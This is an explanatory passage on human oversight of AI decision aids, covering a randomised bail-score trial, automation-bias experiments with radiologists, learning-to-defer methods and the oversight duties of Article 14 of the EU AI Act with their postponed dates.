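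In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release people on a signature or require them to deposit cash. A scoring system used a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to predict whether they would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation, and the researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation.

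| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and score both favoured release on signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and score both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% |

A judge who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but her decisions were no more accurate. When Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how the score would have performed alone, it tended to do worse than the judge, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

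Nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random assignment partly solves this. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 people would behave well if released. If the judge releases 600 of those 800 without seeing the score and 620 after seeing it, she wrongly requires bail from 200 and 180 respectively. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if the unknown number were 750. For the score alone, the researchers could calculate only a range, because when the score favoured release and the judge required bail, they could not observe how the person would have behaved if released.

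The trial tested a simple scoring system in one county, so it is weak evidence about other tools. A misclassification rate also gives the same weight to an unnecessary demand for bail as to a release that leads to a violent crime. Someone who thought the second mistake much worse might judge the harsher score more favourably. But other research on courts has not found large benefits either. Reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

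### Automation bias

In the bail hearings, the judge often went against the score, but in other settings people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes a drug the software recommends despite an allergy mentioned in the patient's notes, and an error of omission if she overlooks a fracture because the software did not mark it.

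*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

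| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers missed more than half of the machine's mistakes. The product was imaginary and was wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these percentages may not apply to real clinics. The correct suggestions probably also helped some readers, and if so, the gap overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

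Still, the result shows why a human check may catch fewer errors than people expect. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the person in 1 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.02 per cent of cases. But if the person misses 54.5 per cent of the machine's errors, as the very experienced radiologists did, 1.09 per cent of the final decisions will be wrong for that reason alone, slightly more than if she worked without the machine. For checking the machine's answers to be more accurate than working alone, she has to catch more than half of its errors and add almost none herself.

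Results with real radiographs are less alarming. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw a program's decision and a heatmap of the image areas that influenced it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback improves overall accuracy if the program is right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is about 42 per cent. Wrong feedback changed some participants' diagnoses even though they had already committed to them.

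The students became 4.4 points more accurate overall but 3.4 points less accurate on the images that showed disease or injury. If missing a fracture is much worse than suspecting one that isn't there, the feedback may have increased the harm they would do even though it improved their score.

Advice, whether good or bad, often affects inexperienced people the most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this point about junior doctors, though it also found a gain of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists in subtle cases. Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a visual or written explanation sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more, and people rely on the machine more when its output is harder to check.

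The way a company organises its operators' work can also make them less attentive. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the Arizona crash in which a test driver was looking at her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber, which ran the test, for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Drawing on design principles from the engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe recommends giving operators enough time and feedback, letting them act in small steps where possible, and making reversible errors visible before they do serious harm.

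### Learning which cases to pass on

Designers can train a system to choose which cases to hand over. In this approach, called learning to defer, one part of the program makes a prediction and another decides whether to use it or pass the case to a person. Madras and colleagues set out the original version in *Predict Responsibly* (2017).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors count equally and asking is free, the best policy is to defer when

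probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the machine's best answer is right,

with both probabilities calculated for the case at hand. The program can learn to approximate this policy from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. It therefore needs to know where the person makes mistakes as well as how often.

They recommend training both parts together, because the best prediction program depends on who will handle the other cases. Suppose a small program can learn to read only one of two kinds of scan. If designers train it alone, it will learn the more common kind. But if a radiologist already reads that kind perfectly, it would be more useful for the program to learn the rare kind and pass the common scans to her.

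Giving each case to whoever is more likely to be right can be dangerous when errors differ in severity. Suppose a program and a doctor are assessing a patient with chest pain. The program has a 5 per cent chance of missing a heart attack, and the doctor has a 6 per cent chance of sending a healthy person to hospital. The program is more likely to be right, so the policy leaves the case with it. If a missed heart attack does 1,000 units of harm and a needless visit does 1, the program's expected harm is 50 units and the doctor's is 0.06. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula can weight errors differently, but someone has to supply the weights, so the problem of severity-weighting remains.

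A person's error rate also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. If a program correctly cleared 78 per cent of healthy patients at any hour and otherwise matched the radiologists, it should hand cases over to them in the early morning and handle cases itself in the late morning.

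Mou and colleagues built a program that uses the person's recent record to estimate how reliable she is now. It outperformed ordinary learned deferral on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the tests used simulated people. The program can measure the person's accuracy only on cases it hands over. If it stops deferring because she is tired, it can't detect that she has recovered unless it sends her an occasional case. In medicine or lending, the correct answer may also arrive months later, too late to show how tired someone is today.

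Deferring to people can make them less reliable, because every case adds to their workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that workload and fatigue also affect whether an expert is available. A doctor who is sent 50 doubtful cases an hour may not judge the fiftieth as well as the first.

It may be better to ask the person for a missing fact than to hand over the whole case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a program that knows a patient's vital signs but not the medical history the patient would tell a doctor. In an extreme version, a treatment is right if exactly one of two unrelated facts is true, and each is as likely to be true as false. The program knows whether the first is true and the doctor knows whether the second is, so either one deciding alone would be right half the time. Handing over the case doesn't help, but if the doctor tells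 the program what she knows, the program will always be right. A real doctor could look up the vital signs, so the advantage of asking would usually be smaller.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some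 exceptions for police and border authorities.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for this bias between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness may not be enough to make a radiologist notice a wrong suggestion, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Dobbe cites critics who fear that human oversight will become a rubber stamp, with frontline staff blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. A regulator could test for rubber-stamping by inserting known errors into a system's output and counting how many its overseers correct.

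These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
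|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), including employment, essential services, law enforcement and justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I), including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 affects them only indirectly. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the duties generally apply to systems already in use on the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A European court that already used a risk score like the one in Dane County could therefore keep using it until then without meeting Article 14's requirements, unless the score's design changed significantly.
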